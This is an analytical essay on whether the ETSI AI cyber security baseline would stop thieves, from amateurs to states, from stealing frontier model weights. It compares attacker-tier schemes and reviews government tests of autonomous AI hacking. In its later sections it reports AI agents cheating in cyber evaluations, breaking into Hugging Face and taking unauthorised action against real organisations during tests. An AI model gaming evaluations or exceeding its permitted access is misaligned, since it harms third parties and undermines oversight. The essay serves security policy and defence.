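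The requirements would probably stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000 (OC1) most of the time. RAND's experts gave such an attacker a 40–60% chance of making progress against an average technology company by exploiting unpatched software. But separate development environments and least privilege should ensure that the first computer the amateur breaks into has no access to the weights. The biggest risk is probably an engineer who has access and still uses an old, leaked password. Multifactor authentication would normally stop this attack, but the baseline does not explicitly require it.

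The outcome is much harder to judge against a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000 (OC2). This attacker has time to study the company, send a few engineers convincing fake emails and move from one system to another. Least privilege would make each step harder, and the logs would record at least some of the steps. But our imaginary developer does not analyse its logs, so it might discover the intruder only after the weights had been stolen. It may also have copies of the weights on laptops, because the requirements do not explicitly restrict them to servers. The requirements might stop some of these attackers, but a developer could not rely on them.

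The requirements would probably fail against ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million (OC3). The requirements on outside components and software would close some routes, but the attackers could look for a flaw unknown to the software's maker, or bribe someone. RAND's experts gave each of these methods a 60–80% chance of making progress. If the first layer of security failed, the developer would have no second, independent layer.

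Insiders also belong to OC3, and least privilege reduces the risk they pose. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can copy the weights has a one in 1,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year. The chance that at least one will try is about 18% if 200 people have that access and about 2% if 20 do. Cutting the number of people reduces the risk whatever the true figure is. However, the remaining 20 still have the access they need to steal the weights, and the developer has no duty to check their backgrounds, require a second person's approval or watch for signs of trouble.

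A standard operation by a leading intelligence service (OC4) would very likely succeed. Such a service could get a spy hired, intercept communications or send someone to the building. A developer that ignores every recommendation would be poorly prepared for any of these methods. It might not know the weights had been stolen, since the service would have no reason to reveal the theft.

The requirements would not stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states (OC5) either, but that alone is not a fair criticism of the baseline, since no requirements that a small firm could follow would come close to RAND SL5. OC3 and OC4 are a more useful test, because RAND lists measures against both that a large company could start to introduce with existing technology. A developer could adopt many of those measures as its "proportionate protections", but it could also do far less and still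 claim to meet the same provision.

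## Whether "proportionate" protection would lead a frontier developer to strong security

A supporter of the baseline could object that no sensible frontier developer would do so little. The ETSI standard requires Developers to analyse the threats to their own systems and to protect confidential weights in proportion. A business with little to lose can therefore take few precautions, while a frontier developer that applies the same requirement in good faith may need isolated servers, guards and checks on its staff. On this view, ETSI does not have to define a frontier developer or rewrite the standard each time models become more valuable, because the requirements scale automatically.

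This is probably the best defence of the baseline, and ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives a small example of how it can work. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that a chatbot will read. ETSI suggests that a company rate this risk as high if its chatbot helps with recruitment but low if the chatbot only summarises internal documents, so that the same weakness gets more attention where more is at stake.

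It is less clear that the same process would lead to strong protection for frontier weights. That depends on what "proportionate" means and who decides.

### What "proportionate" means

Neither the standard nor the guide defines the word. The guide does explain "regularly", which can mean anything from continuously for high risks to once a year for lower ones, but it has no similar explanation for "proportionate". Protection could be proportionate to at least four things:

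- the commercial value of the weights to the developer
- the skill and persistence of the likely thieves
- the harm a thief could do to other people
- the developer's size and budget.

These meanings of "proportionate" can call for different levels of protection. A start-up with 30 employees might train a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but be able to afford only modest defences. The provision's wording fits commercial value best, since the provision applies where weights "could be confidential", and confidentiality mainly matters to the owner of a secret. But the wording does not rule out the other meanings.

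The developer decides, at least at first, what protection is proportionate. When it decides whether to create a system, it has to document the security risks and its plans for reducing them. No provision requires it to publish this documentation or show it to a regulator.

UK data protection law shows that tighter wording is possible. It also lets an organisation consider cost when choosing security measures, but requires it to consider the risk to the people whose data it holds. The ETSI standard has no similar rule about people who might be harmed if model weights were stolen.

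### From threat modelling to controls

The process starts with a list of threats. Developers and System Operators must analyse threats, but DSIT removed the draft provision on adversaries' motives, and no remaining provision requires the list to include a foreign intelligence service. A developer that leaves states off the list can do every later step carefully and still end up with weak defences.

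One provision may discourage a developer from completing the list. Developers must tell System Operators about AI security threats that they cannot resolve, and System Operators must tell End-users. Read literally, this could require a developer that wrote "we could not stop an intelligence service from copying our weights" to tell its customers. A nervous company might prefer not to write that sentence, although a lawyer could argue that the provision exists to help customers protect their own systems, which a theft of weights might not affect.

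The next step is to estimate how likely and how serious each threat is. ETSI advises developers to consider the effects on "stakeholders", the model and the broader system. Stakeholders could include the victims of a cyber attack carried out with a stolen model, but only if the developer thinks of them that way.

Under provision 5.1.3-1.3, System Operators must apply controls to the risks they have identified, based on considerations that include "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a company is willing to accept. A frontier developer that runs its own model is also a System Operator, so the provision applies to it.

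A company that identifies a risk must respond to it, but the provision lets the company choose whether to consider harm to outsiders. Each company also sets its own risk tolerance, so a cautious company and a reckless one can both comply. The provision does not apply when a company acts only as a Developer, for example by storing an unreleased model, though the company would probably still consider cost when deciding what is proportionate.

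The threat model can also become outdated. The developer must repeat its threat modelling when it introduces or changes a setting, but regular reviews are only recommended. If a foreign government started a large programme to steal AI models, that would not change the developer's settings, so no requirement would clearly oblige the developer to update its threat model. Protection under the baseline may therefore not increase automatically as threats grow.

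### What the guides add

In the Code, the UK government encourages Developers to use the implementation guide to "confirm what requirements are specified for different types of AI systems". The guide has no scenario specifically for frontier developers, and the closest is a technology company that sells access to its own model. *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new Code* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the UK guide's version of this scenario in nearly the same words as ETSI uses.

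The description omits how capable the model is, how much it cost to train and who might want to steal it. The company could be one of the largest AI developers or a start-up with 40 employees. ETSI suggests that the company keep its weights in isolated storage, but does not explain when a developer would need more than the guide recommends. This is understandable, since ETSI had announced it as a guide for small and medium-sized firms "and other stakeholders".

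DSIT said it had moved the draft's material on adversaries into the UK guide. In ETSI's version, the advice on Principle 3, which covers threats and risks, contains almost nothing about who the attackers are or what they want. Its most specific example is a new kind of prompt injection that has become popular in "the hacking community".

A diligent developer could still come to consider state attackers by following the references. ETSI recommends MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, for the technology company's threat model. The catalogue also describes hacking groups, including some linked to governments. But a company can use it as a checklist of techniques without asking which of those groups would want its weights.

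The guide also gives some attention to harm to outsiders. ETSI advises the technology company to consider the "safety, ethical, social, and regulatory consequences" of people jailbreaking its model or relying on it too much. It also recommends that specialists from several fields review the threat model, and one of them might well ask what a thief could do with the weights. However, ETSI connects these consequences to use of the running service, not to theft. Its advice on rating risks names only copyright violation, because the company could be legally liable for it.

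The advice on personal data is more definite, perhaps because the law already protects the people concerned. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, was one of the technical reviewers of the UK guide, according to the NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. The UK has no equivalent regulator for the harm that stolen weights might do.

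### An example with invented figures

Suppose a frontier developer has included states in its threat model and is considering a measure such as isolated storage for its weights. The measure would cost $300 million and cut the chance of theft by five percentage points. A theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion, for example through cyber attacks using the stolen model. These figures are invented.

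The expected benefit to the company is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million. The measure costs $300 million, so the company declines it. Including the $20 billion that other people would lose, the expected benefit is 5% of $22 billion, or $1.1 billion, which is $800 million more than the cost. The company's arithmetic is correct, and it could describe its decision as proportionate. Economists call the $20 billion an externality, a cost that falls on people who have no part in the decision.

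The same method gives different results for other measures. This table is also invented, and each measure's effect is in addition to those above it.

| Measure | Cost | Cut in chance of theft | Benefit to company | Benefit to everyone | Worth it for company | Worth it for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger log-ins | $20 million | 10 points | $200 million | $2.2 billion | Yes | Yes |
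| Insider threat programme | $60 million | 4 points | $80 million | $880 million | Yes | Yes |
| Isolated weight storage | $300 million | 5 points | $100 million | $1.1 billion | No | Yes |
| Completely separate data centres | $2 billion | 5 points | $100 million | $1.1 billion | No | No |

The defenders of the baseline are right about the first two measures. A company that considers only its own losses would buy both, even though neither is explicitly required. It would not buy measures like isolated storage, which cost more than they save the company but much less than they save everyone. The last row shows that the most expensive security is not always worthwhile, even when everyone's losses are counted.

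Whether isolated storage is worth the money depends on how much a theft would harm others. If that harm were less than $4 billion, the total loss would be less than $6 billion, and cutting the chance of theft by five percentage points would not justify spending $300 million. The harm might be that small if other companies were about to release equally capable models. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm, and the baseline does not require a developer to make one.

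The company's own loss matters just as much. If a theft would cost the company more than $6 billion, it would buy isolated storage out of self-interest. A loss that large is plausible for a company whose business depends on one model, especially if a rival could use the stolen weights to sell a cheaper service.

An intelligence service might instead use the stolen model only for its own hacking and never compete for customers. If that theft cost the company $200 million, cutting the chance of it by five percentage points would be worth only $10 million to the company. A company's incentive to protect its weights may therefore be weakest against some of the attackers who could do the most harm.

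### Pressure from outside

Several outside pressures could make a developer spend more than this calculation suggests.

In the example, liability would lead the developer to buy isolated storage if it expected to pay at least $4 billion of the $20 billion harm to others. But victims would have to show that the attacker used this particular model and that the developer had been careless. The developer could cite its conformance with the baseline, a European Standard, as evidence of reasonable care. A court would not have to accept this argument, but the baseline might still weaken the incentive to buy the storage.

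The baseline recommends that companies check whether their outside providers follow it, and ETSI suggests asking those providers for evidence. A bank or government department that does this could have a lot of influence over a model developer. However, customers mostly worry about their own data and whether the service works, and someone could copy the weights without affecting either. Customers may also be satisfied once the developer proves that it meets the baseline.

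An insurer could inspect a developer's security and charge less if it is good, but the discount would reflect only the claims the insurer might have to pay. If a policy pays up to $500 million for a theft, cutting the chance of theft by five percentage points saves the insurer at most $25 million on average. A discount of that size would not persuade the developer to spend $300 million on security.

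News of a theft could damage a developer's reputation with customers and investors, and might lead ministers to regulate. This gives the developer a reason to protect its model weights, but a much weaker one if the theft is likely to stay secret.

A developer can publicly promise stronger security than the baseline requires. Journalists and employees can then compare what the company does with what it promised. Promises that name specific measures or attackers are also more precise than a requirement for "proportionate" protection. But the company writes them itself and can usually change them.

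Together these pressures could be substantial, and they may explain why a real developer would do much more than the minimum. But most of them would exist without the baseline, which adds mainly to the pressure from customers.

### Whether two assessors would agree

An outside assessor could correct a developer that sets its protections too low, but would need criteria for judging them. ETSI's guide explicitly leaves out how to verify conformance. TS 104 216 is meant to cover this, and ETSI describes it as guidance on how to "evaluate and validate AI systems" against the standard.

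*A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025) listed six active or proposed projects in May 2025, and TS 104 216 was not among them. Wired-Gov described it as still in development in January 2026. Its treatment of the weights provision could greatly affect which developers pass an assessment. An assessor who only has to confirm that the developer has recorded a judgement will pass almost any careful document, whereas one with a list of minimum measures could fail a developer that lacks them, even if it has explained why very well.

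Without such a list, two competent assessors could easily disagree. For example, a laboratory might encrypt its stored weights, use multifactor authentication and have alerts for unusual access, but let any of about 150 employees copy the weights without a second person's approval. Its threat model might cover criminals and dishonest staff but not states.

One assessor passes the laboratory because it has analysed its threats, used several of the measures in ETSI's guide and kept within its own risk tolerance. The other fails it, arguing that a foreign state would obviously want these weights and that no single employee should be able to copy them. Both can defend their verdicts from the provision's wording. If the laboratory chooses and pays its assessor, it has a reason to prefer the first.

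ETSI faced an easier version of this problem with connected devices. It published a separate specification for testing them, and Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* cites the BSI's view that this makes test results comparable. The device standard addresses "elementary attacks on fundamental design weaknesses", such as easily guessed passwords. Two testers who try the same passwords should get the same result, but they have no equivalent test for whether protections are proportionate.

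More frequent assessment would help with only part of this. In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a general method for automated, continuous assessment of AI systems. Software using such a method could check every day whether encryption is on and how many people can reach the weights, but somebody would still have to decide whether 150 people is too many.

ETSI plans a report, TR 104 159, that will apply the standard to generative AI and be more prescriptive "where necessary". The announced subjects include deepfakes, misinformation, copyright and confidentiality risks. Confidentiality risks could include the theft of model weights, though the announcement does not mention it.

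### Evidence of use

If frontier developers published how they meet the weights provision, outsiders could see what those developers consider proportionate. The launch documents give little indication of whether any do. Neither the UK government's publication page for the Code nor ETSI's announcement of EN 304 223 names a company that follows the requirements or a scheme that certifies compliance.

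This is weak evidence about use today, because companies can adopt a standard long after its launch. A proper answer would require checking developers' security statements, certification firms' services, government contracts and any figures DSIT has on uptake. DSIT promised in *AI cyber security* to work with organisations across the economy to support adoption, which is useful but doesn't show how many organisations follow the Code or how well.

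The national editions in Estonia and Slovenia make the text available there, but they are not evidence that any developer uses it. EU law gave developers little reason to use it. In May 2025, Cadzow noted that ETSI had not been invited to respond to the European request for standards to support the AI Act.

Certification was also still a future aim when ETSI published its guide that month. ETSI intended the guide to support later standards that could "inform future assurance and certification programmes", and thought it would also help organisations planning to buy AI services.

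Such a buyer would learn little from a certificate alone about how well a frontier developer protects its weights. The buyer could ask which attackers the developer considered, whether it counted harm to others, and which measures it rejected because of cost. The developer might reasonably keep some details secret, since a list of missing defences would help a thief, but it could show them to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement.

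## Whether attacker tiers can be written into a standard and kept current

Assessors would disagree less if EN 304 223 specified which attackers a developer's defences have to stop. A standards body works by agreement between companies and governments, so it might struggle to agree on definitions of attackers, test anyone against them or keep them up to date. But the Common Criteria for security products, the IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems and the EU's Cybersecurity Act all grade security by the attacker.

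### How the Common Criteria score an attack

Laboratories use the Common Criteria to evaluate products such as smart cards and firewalls. The manufacturer chooses how strong an attack the product should resist, and the laboratory then looks for a successful attack within that limit. The evaluation method of the Common Criteria (2022) rates an attack by adding up points for five factors, without referring to types of attacker such as criminal gangs or intelligence services.

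| Factor | Fewest points | In between | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | One day or less: 0 | Two months: 7 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | None: 0 | Proficient: 3, expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3, sensitive: 7 | Known to a few individuals: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1, moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
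| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4, custom-made: 7 | Several kinds of custom-made equipment: 9 |

An attack worth up to 9 points is Basic, 10–13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 is Moderate, 20–24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High. Suppose testers break into a product with an attack worth 21 points. The product fails if the manufacturer claimed that it resists High attacks, but passes if the manufacturer claimed only that it resists Moderate ones.

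The method includes a worked example about guessing a PIN. The shortest PIN allowed has four different digits, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. The system also bans 14 rising or falling sequences such as 4567, which leaves 5,026. On average, an attacker has to try half of them, or 2,513. The terminal allows 60 guesses an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours.

The attack takes 42 hours, which is more than a day but less than a week, so it scores 1 point for time. The attacker needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, so these score 0. Access is harder to score. Nobody controls the terminals, which suggests unlimited access and 0 points. The example calls the access "easy", which is worth 1 point, but the method defines "easy" as needing less than a day. By that definition, access for this attack would be "moderate", which is worth 4.

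The total could be 1, 2 or 5, and the published answer is 1. All three are at the weak end of the scale, so the disagreement does not matter here, but it could for an attack near the boundary between two bands. The values are, by the method's own description, "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Still, two assessors who disagree about access can see where they differ, which is much harder when they disagree about whether a protection is "proportionate".

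This method is also a European Standard, like EN 304 223. European standards bodies adopted it as ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), and the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) confirms that the two versions have the same technical content. Another European Standard, iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), also includes a way to calculate attack potential. Consensus bodies can therefore agree on how to grade attacks, at least for products.

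The Common Criteria certify products, and a certificate for a frontier developer's storage software would reveal little about its staff. Evaluators may also visit the manufacturer's sites and interview employees to check whether they follow the written security procedures, but they do not try to bribe an engineer or break into the building.

An evaluator could use the five factors to rate a theft of model weights, since time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment all affect how hard the theft is. The method also lets the evaluator treat an attack as impossible if the intruder needs two weeks inside a building and regular patrols would catch them, unless the intruder can do the same thing over a network.

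### Different levels for different parts of a site

IEC 62443 is better suited to a whole organisation. It covers control systems in places such as factories and power stations, and defines its levels by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* lists the levels. RAND also uses "SL", but its scale is unrelated.

- **IEC SL 0:** no particular protection
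- **IEC SL 1:** protection against casual or accidental violations
- **IEC SL 2:** protection against deliberate attacks with simple means, low resources, general skills and low motivation
- **IEC SL 3:** protection against sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, skills specific to industrial systems and moderate motivation
- **IEC SL 4:** protection against sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, the same specialist skills and high motivation

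The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, explains that the site's owner divides the site into zones, assesses the risks to each and sets a target level for each, so one level doesn't have to cover everything. A frontier developer could do the same. It might choose the highest level for the servers that store its weights, a lower one for the systems its researchers use every day and a still lower one for the office printers. The owner also has to assess the connections between zones, which the standard calls conduits. A thief would use these connections to get from the printers to the weights.

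Testing is less demanding than the definitions suggest. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013) sets out the security requirements, and an assessor mainly checks whether a system has the capabilities listed for its level. The assessor doesn't have to recruit attackers with "moderate motivation" to test it. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) describes a certification programme for off-the-shelf products that uses the standard, but a site made of certified products can still be insecure if its owner connects them badly.

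The definitions are also vague. "Moderate resources" could mean $50,000 to one owner and $5 million to another. But this vagueness has probably helped the levels to last. According to the ISASecure certification programme, attackers' means, resources, skills and motivation have all increased significantly. In response, the Institute kept the existing levels and recommended IEC SL 2 as the minimum, because IEC SL 1 covers only casual or accidental misuse.

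### Attackers in EU law

The EU's Cybersecurity Act grades attackers in a law. It provides the framework for European certification schemes, each of which can use up to three levels of assurance. The consolidated text from the European Union (2025) describes them as follows:

| Level | What the evaluation aims to minimise | Minimum checks | Who can vouch for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks of incidents and attacks | Review of technical documents | The provider itself, if the scheme allows it, or an accredited assessor |
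| Substantial | Known risks, and attacks by people with limited skills and resources | No publicly known vulnerabilities, tests of security functions | Normally an accredited assessor |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same checks to a higher standard, plus penetration testing | A national authority, or an assessor with its approval or delegation |

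Penetration testing, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would, is required only at the high level, where providers also can't certify themselves. This would be a good model for frontier weights because it limits a developer's ability to pick a lenient assessor.

The Act's definitions are even shorter than those of IEC 62443. Nobody could build a test from "significant skills and resources" alone, so each scheme has to fill in the details. The Act therefore keeps the description of the attacker in the law and leaves the parts most likely to change to the schemes. These schemes can cover products, services and processes, but not a whole company. A developer's process for storing weights might qualify, though somebody would first have to write a suitable scheme.

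*The Cybersecurity Act 2* (European Commission, 2026) proposes replacing the current Act, so the three levels may change. Certification under the current Act is voluntary unless another law requires it.

### Where the objections are strongest

A standards body can describe an attacker as a hundred people working for a year without revealing any secret technique. But because some of what intelligence services can do is secret, the body might not be able to choose measures that would defeat such an attacker. The Cybersecurity Act suggests a partial solution, since a national authority controls the certificates at the high level and may know things it cannot publish. The NCSC could play this role in the UK. However, outsiders would have to trust its verdict, and an American developer might not want the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, to inspect the defences around its model weights.

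Testing is a bigger problem. Under the Common Criteria, an attack that takes more than six months and experts in several fields scores 27 points on those factors alone. That is already Beyond High, so a product can pass at the highest level and still be vulnerable to such an attack. RAND's OC4 attackers have a year and 100 people, so a full OC4 operation would also be Beyond High. An OC3 operation fits the scale better, since three months, experts in several fields and restricted knowledge add up to 21 points, or High. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that existing methods are much better at testing whether a product resists criminals than whether it resists states.

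Evaluators are also unlikely to find attacks far above the level they are testing. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security does not expect them to test whether such attacks would work (*Scheme Note 22*, 2022). FMV, the defence agency it belongs to, adds that evaluators typically don't recognise vulnerabilities that require very high attack potential to exploit. For state attackers, a standard would therefore have to rely mostly on checking that the recommended measures are in place.

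Few companies would use the highest tiers, and national standards bodies may not want to spend years on rules for a handful of foreign firms. Standards also need work after publication. The Maintenance Board's 2024 document of corrections and interpretations runs to 188 pages. But European bodies already write for narrow markets. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains how to score attacks on a single type of product. It is a separate document with its own version number, so ENISA can change the guidance without reopening the main standard. A short annex on model weights could work the same way.

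The worry that detailed rules would help attackers is reasonable but easier to manage. A standard can state the attacker tier and the general measures while each developer keeps its network plans and test results private. A thief would still learn the minimum protections to expect, but RAND has already published this kind of detail, so ETSI would reveal little by doing the same.

### What AI models can do without a human attacker

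All these methods assume that skilled attacks take skilled people, or at least a lot of time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing how far this is still true.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the aim is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which makes it a fairly good comparison for stealing weights. The attack has 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between computers. AISI estimated that humans would need 20 hours to complete it.

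Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished in six of ten attempts. But the network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was trying to stop the intruder.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. The evidence is weakest for long tasks, because only six take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so the scores need some caution.

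The newest result is more relevant to a well-defended company. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to prepare and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

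Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, split into corporate, management and research areas. The models started with a network connection but no login details, and had to take control of the research area's Windows systems by recovering an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. They formed theories about the defences, designed experiments and built their own tools.

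| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. At the median cost, the $10,000 budget of RAND's OC2 attacker would pay for 59 runs of the newer model. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally limit help with attacks, so this figure does not show that anyone with $10,000 could do the same.

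The test was also easier than a real break-in in several ways. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI had turned off a Windows protection for login credentials because it did not work well in the simulation, and no security team was watching. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into "any hardened organization today", but he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

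Two other findings make it less likely that the result is an artefact of the simulation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the tasks rated easy, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When AISI let AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity, though a skilled security team would probably do better.

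Safeguards on commercial models also offer less protection once similar models are available to download. AISI found in July that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that this does not show whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability.

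### Whether fixed tiers would go out of date

Falling costs are a serious problem for tiers defined by money or time. The UK government published its draft code in May 2024, and ETSI adopted EN 304 223 about 19 months later. Over that period, task length would grow about fivefold if it doubled every eight months, and about sixteenfold if it doubled every 4.7 months. Task length is only a rough guide to what an attacker can do, but a tier for "ten professionals with $1 million" could describe a very different threat by the time the standard was adopted.

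The Common Criteria partly avoid this problem because they score the attack. A particular attack can become easier and move down the scale without changing the definition of High. An example, with invented figures, is an attack on a server that stores weights, carried out first by a human expert and then by a less skilled person using an AI model.

| Factor | Human expert | Less skilled person with AI |
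|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Access | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **20 (High)** | **11 (Enhanced-Basic)** |

A server that is claimed to resist Moderate attacks passes in the first case and fails in the second, although the server has not changed. An evaluator might count an AI model without safeguards as specialised equipment, which would add 4 points and make the attack Moderate, but the server would still fail. It would be hard to call the model specialised equipment once anyone could download it.

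The method already allows for changes of this kind. When evaluators assess a system built from certified parts, they can normally skip vulnerabilities that were public before the earlier evaluation, but they must reconsider any that new technology has clearly made much easier to exploit. The Swedish certification body also requires a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass before the final report. These rules keep an evaluation current while it is under way, but someone still has to repeat it after the certificate is issued.

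RAND's classes could be adapted too. A standard could require a developer to withstand a three-month attack by ten experienced professionals using the best AI tools available to attackers at the time of the test. The tier would then become harder to meet as the tools improved, without another vote on the standard. Developers might object that defences that passed this year could fail next year, and that they could not rebuild a data centre every time a new model came out, but attackers would have the new model whether or not the standard accounted for it.

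A standard that does not specify an attacker can still become outdated. A developer that judged its protections "proportionate" in 2025 may have assumed that only a large criminal gang could get through a hardened network. If one person with a model can now do it, that judgement is wrong, but EN 304 223 contains no stated assumption about attackers for an assessor to check. A written tier can also become outdated, but a reader can see the assumption behind it and ask for a new test.

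A good argument against attacker tiers is that if skilled attacks become cheap, every organisation needs better basic security, and working out who the attackers are might be a distraction. Haigh's advice to all organisations after the Zero Energy result included fixing vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and monitoring continuously for intruders. He acknowledged that none of it was new and said that the necessary standards already exist. This supports raising the baseline, but a frontier developer's attackers would have the same cheap tools as well as spies, money and patience.

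AI may also make some tests cheaper. If a run against a simulated network costs a few hundred dollars, a developer could test its defences against the latest model every month instead of waiting for an annual exercise with human experts. These tests would cover only part of a state operation, which can also include bribery and physical entry.

### When the intruder is the developer's own model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that a developer's own systems can be the intruder. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes several incidents across the sector in which agents under evaluation did things their operators had not intended.

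Such an agent does not fit easily into tiers designed for people. It has no budget of its own and nobody has recruited it, but it may already be running on the developer's network, close to the weights. It is especially hard to place in IEC 62443, where skill and motivation rise together from one level to the next. An agent that acts outside its task might count as an accidental violation, at IEC SL 1, while having skills that belong at IEC SL 3 or 4.

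The Common Criteria points system works better for AI agents because it gives no points for motivation. An assessor could score what an agent would need to do to reach the weights, starting from the access it already has. The draft RAND SL5 standard instead treats the model as a kind of insider. Either approach would be more useful than a list of human attackers, provided the standard specified that the developer's own models count as attackers.

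Testing for this is itself risky. AISI disclosed that in one of its cyber challenges in July, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. A standard that required developers to attack their own defences with their best models would need to require similar precautions.
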